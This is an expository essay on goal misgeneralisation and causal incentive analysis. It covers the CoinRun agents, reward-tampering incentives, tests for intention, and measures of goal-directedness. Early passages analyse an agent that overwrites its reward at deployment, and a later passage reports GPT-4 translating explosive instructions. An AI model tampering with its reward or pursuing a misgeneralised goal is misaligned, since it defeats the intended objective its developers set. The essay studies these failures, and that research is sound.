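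Tampering can be both a misgeneralisation and the correct generalisation because the two descriptions rely on different utilities. Suppose an agent can overwrite its reward at deployment but not in training. A policy of always doing the task and a policy of tampering whenever possible would then behave identically in training.

| Choice at deployment | Observed reward | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|
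| Do the task | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrite the reward | 10 | 0 |

If the utility node contains the intended utility, the tampering agent scores 0 and has misgeneralised. If the node contains the observed reward, as in the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the tampering agent is optimal, and the agent that does the task gets a tenth of the available reward while competently pursuing another goal. Taken literally, the definition of Langosco and colleagues would then classify the well-behaved agent as misgeneralising, because they treat the training reward as the intended objective.

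Whichever label we choose, the incentive criteria do not determine which of these agents training will produce. With the observed reward as the utility, there is an ICI on the memory location at deployment, so an optimal agent tampers. To predict that a trained agent will tamper too, Bengio and colleagues add the premise that it keeps trying to maximise the reward it expects. The CoinRun agents show that this premise does not hold in general, but they had no understanding of how a computer calculated their reward. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with agents that do, which they accept takes a high level of understanding of computers and machine learning. Language models know what a reward function is, yet they rarely rewrote their own in the experiment described earlier. This is evidence against a strong general drive for reward in those models, but it does not rule out such a drive in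 more capable ones.

### The post that never came

The researchers who developed the incentive criteria planned to address misgeneralisation. Their series of posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, lists generalisation among its topics, and Ward and colleagues ended their post on reward hacking by promising to look at misgeneralisation in the next one. When a reader later commented that there was no next post, Everitt replied that it had been put off and that most of its content would come from a paper on causal world models. The post seems never to have appeared. In April 2025, the Causal Incentives Working Group's publication list included that paper but no incentive criterion for misgeneralisation.

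*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent can stay close to optimal under a large set of changes to its environment only if it has learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer the agent is to optimal, the closer its model is to the true one.

The theorem applies to agents that generalise well. In the coin model, an agent that always goes right loses half of the available utility when the coin moves, so the theorem does not cover it unless we tolerate a loss that large. Its failure also does not show that it lacks a causal model, because an agent could know exactly where the coin is and how to reach it and still head for the wall.

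## Can the learned goal be put into the diagram?

We can replace the training utility in a causal influence diagram with the goal a system has learned, but we first have to find out what that goal is. Several proposed methods might help. For each one, we can ask what input it needs, whether it distinguishes the two policies in the coin model, and whether the result is still a criterion about incentives.

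The goals *follow the coin* and *go right* produce the same behavior in training, where the coin is always on the right, but at deployment the coin is on the left 50% of the time. Going right also takes the agent to a wall.

### Relabelling the utility node

Suppose we somehow know that the agent learned to seek the wall. We replace the utility node with one that equals 1 if the agent reaches the wall and 0 otherwise. The agent goes right and gets 1. It would get 0 if the wall variable took the value it would have had after going left, so there is now an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the wall. There is no response incentive on the coin, because the coin no longer affects the utility. Both results fit an agent that always goes right. For an agent that follows the coin, we keep the original node, and the wall has no ICI.

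The relabelled diagram can also show the misgeneralised agent's instrumental goals. If a closed gate blocks the way to the wall, the diagram admits an ICI on the gate even when the coin is on the near side. A designer could then foresee that the agent might try to open the gate.

These are ordinary incentive criteria, but they only describe what follows from the learned goal. To detect that the goal is wrong, we have to compare it with the intended goal. The learned goal may also be hard to write down. The coin still had some influence on the CoinRun agents, so a utility that depends only on the wall would not describe them exactly.

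### Retraining the system

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper uses this test to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

Each variable gets a second node, its *mechanism*, which represents the rule that determines the variable from its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the policy. An ordinary intervention changes a variable in a single episode after training, when the policy can no longer adapt. A mechanism intervention changes the rule in every episode, so the system can learn about the change.

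In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on its chosen side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse could learn this, it would choose left. It would also choose left if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice usually carried the mouse to the side opposite its choice.

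So the mouse's policy responds to two mechanisms, one for its position and one for its utility. To find out which variable the mouse values for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues imagine that getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it valued its position only as a way to get the cheese.

We can try the same test on two learning systems in the coin model, one that learns to follow the coin and one that learns a fixed direction.

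| Experiment | Learns to follow the coin | Learns a fixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Train with the coin always on the right | goes right | goes right |
| Retrain with the coin always on the left | goes left | goes left |
| Retrain with a reward for avoiding a coin on the right | goes left | goes left |
| Train with the coin on the right, then move it to the left once | goes left | goes right |

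In the first three experiments, both systems adapt to the reward. Neither would adapt if we moved the wall and retrained, because the wall earns nothing. By the retraining test, then, reaching the coin is the objective of both systems. Only the last experiment distinguishes the two systems, and it does so by testing the trained policy in a new situation, without retraining.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test concerns the training process. They count that process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If heaters cooled rooms, designers would have built thermostats differently, but an existing thermostat would not adapt.

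Their proof that the method recovers the correct diagram also assumes that misgeneralisation does not occur, because it requires agents to make the best decision in every situation after any change to the mechanisms. A system that moves right when the coin is on the left does not meet this requirement, even if that situation never came up in training.

Mechanism nodes are still useful for checking a diagram before we look for incentives in it. In the recommender example, the system earns reward for predicted clicks instead of real ones. If its designers fit the predictor to data from past users, a change in how posts influence users would change the predictor, and therefore the policy. The ordinary diagram does not show this dependence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no mechanism apart from the policies depends on another mechanism.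 The coin model meets this condition, so meeting it does not rule out goal misgeneralisation.

### Asking which outcomes explain the choice

Definitions of intention start from the policy an agent actually follows, whereas an ICI depends on all the optimal policies. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one such definition in 2018, and Ward and colleagues adapted it. An agent intends an outcome, on this definition, if another choice would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

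Ward and colleagues also corrected a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, under which an agent can intend a *particular* outcome only if it is the best possible one. Suppose a recommender earns the most when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the older account, the recommender intends the user to watch only in this case, which it can't influence. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes outcomes that would have happened whatever the agent did.

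To test for intention, we keep the variable's actual value and switch to another decision, whereas to test for an ICI, we keep the decision and change the variable.

If the utility in the coin model is reaching the wall, an agent that goes right intends to reach it, because going left would be just as good if reaching the wall were guaranteed. But if we use the training utility, the agent does not intend to reach the wall, because in training going left would earn 0 even with the wall guaranteed, while going right earns 1. When the coin is on the left, going left is already better than going right, so no outcome explains the agent's choice. This definition therefore needs the learned goal as an input, just as relabelling does.

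Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition of intention that needs no utility function: an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They apply this to the CoinRun experiments by placing a coin directly in front of the agent. The agent trained with coins at the end of the level still ran to the end, so they conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end, so they conclude that it had intended to get the coin.

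This separates the two kinds of agent without anyone naming a goal in advance, but it is less clear what the first agent intended. When the wall was permeable, that agent ran straight through it. An agent that wanted only to reach the wall would have had no reason to go on, so by the behavioural test this is evidence against that intention too. If the agent just has a habit of going right, it will carry on whatever outcome we guarantee, and the test will never detect an intention. Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions agree for agents that would be optimal under every intervention and that depart from an alternative policy only for a strict gain, which excludes an agent that keeps going with nothing left to gain.

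The behavioural test can also mislead when the intervention changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it shifted the balance between being helpful and harmless.

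### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a candidate goal by how much better it predicts an agent's decisions than chance does. In a single-decision model, they suppose that an agent with utility U in situation s chooses decision d with probability proportional to

exp(β × E[U | d, s]).

If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it picks the better option. The score uses the β that best fits the agent's behaviour. It is the average logarithm of the probability that this β gives to the agent's actual decisions, minus the same average for random choice.

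For example, a mouse goes towards cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives this a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

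The same calculation for the coin model gives these scores.

| Policy | Training, goal: coin | Training, goal: wall | Deployment, goal: coin | Deployment, goal: wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Go right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The agent's behaviour in training fits both goals perfectly, but its behaviour at deployment shows which policy it learned. If the coin is on the left in 2% of training cases, *go right* already scores slightly lower for the coin (0.60) than for the wall (0.69).

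The measure can also distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. The earlier policy *freeze* goes right if the coin is on the right and otherwise stays put. With staying put as a third option, the maximum score is ln 3, or 1.10. At deployment, *go right* scores 1.10 for the wall, while *freeze* scores only about 0.06 for either the wall or the coin. This comes close to defining misgeneralisation, but it requires the trained policy, the deployment environment and a list of candidate goals. The measure is also not an incentive criterion, because it measures how well a goal fits behaviour, though it can help us choose a utility node for one.

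The list of candidates has to be limited because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the candidates include any utility over its own actions. They also allow β to be negative, so a high score can mean that the agent *avoids* something. An agent that always ran away from the coin would score 0.69 for the coin.

An agent can also do well at the intended goal even when another goal fits its behaviour better. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a small grid to reach a goal area, which they widened from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the score for the best-fitting utility they could find stayed at about 35. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better, even though the route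 was optimal for the true reward. Before calling a case misgeneralisation, we therefore also have to check that the agent does badly at the intended goal.

Means and ends are hard to separate by this method as well. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the decision affects a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A high score for keys, for example, would not show whether the agent wanted the keys themselves or what they open.

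Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a broader objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only shows how well a chosen model fits a system. The objection matters most when we want to predict what the agent will do next, since an agent with the goal of reaching the wall will behave differently from one with the goal of going right once the wall is permeable. It matters less for showing that the CoinRun agents misgeneralised, because both goals differ from getting the coin.

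MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations in which we observe the agent. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

### Language models with a given goal

The follow-up on language models asks a different question. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take the goal from the prompt and measure how fully a model uses its capabilities to achieve it. Their score is

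(model's average result − random result) / (best result its capabilities allow − random result).

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first tested how well each model could estimate heights when that was its only task, and used the results to calculate how tall its towers should be. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, built shorter towers than that, often because they took too few measurements.

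In the coin model at deployment, *follow the coin* scores 1. If we assume the other agent could also go to the coin, *go right* scores (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0, the same as choosing at random. So a low score can show that a model isn't fully pursuing the goal it was given, but not whether it is pursuing another one.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a possible example of a second goal. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate to a goal square in a grid. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in almost every run, so the key might be a weak second goal or just a distraction.

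Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal square were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map could show whether an agent that goes to the wrong place is mistaken about where the goal is, but not which outcomes the agent values.

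### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt start from agents that do generalise well. They prove that an agent must have an approximate causal model to stay close to optimal under many changes, and their proof recovers this model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose the coin is hidden and is on the right with probability 0.8. We tell the agent that we will move it to the left with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The coin is then on the right with probability 0.8 × (1 − q), which falls below one half when q exceeds 0.375. An optimal agent switches from right to left at that point. An observer who sees the switch can recover the original probability by calculating 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If the agent's *regret* (its shortfall from the best possible average) can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere from about q = 0.31 to q = 0.44. The observer can then tell only that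 the probability is between about 0.73 and 0.89.

The coin has to be hidden because the theorem applies only if some change in the environment would change the best policy. In the original coin model, the coin is visible, so following it is the best policy wherever it tends to be.

An agent that always goes right has a regret of 1 if we always move the hidden coin to the left, so it fails the condition of the theorem. In general, an agent with a regret of at most 0.1 under every change in some set cannot lose more than 0.1 under any of those changes by pursuing another goal. This limits how harmful misgeneralisation can be, but the limit comes from the assumption of low regret and does not apply to changes outside the set. Low regret does not give us a definition of misgeneralisation either, because an agent with high regret may have the wrong goal or may just be incompetent.

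Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for *any* utility that depends on the variables in the model. Learning the model therefore does not determine the agent's goal, since the same knowledge would serve an agent that wants the coin and one that wants the wall. The theorem takes the utility as given, so it concerns what an agent must know and is not an incentive criterion.

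Later work relaxes some of the theorem's conditions. The original version covers tasks such as classification, where decisions don't affect utility by changing the environment, but not games like CoinRun. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. It proves that an agent with low regret on enough different goals must have learned an accurate predictive model. That agent receives each goal as an instruction, so the result does not show which goal an agent will adopt when several fit its training.

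Even if we knew the learned goal, we might not be able to predict the agent's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known outcome. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects patients in training, including their blood pressure. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value.

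Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observed in training. For the new patients, the first model gives the two treatments average outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8, and the second gives 0.8 and 0.4. The system could have learned either model, so its past behaviour does not reveal which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also derive a test for when an observer can rule a decision out, which tends to be easier if the new condition was common in training. In this example, the observer can't rule out either treatment. If the system chose the worse one, it might appear to have learned the wrong goal when it had only learned a different model of how the treatments work.
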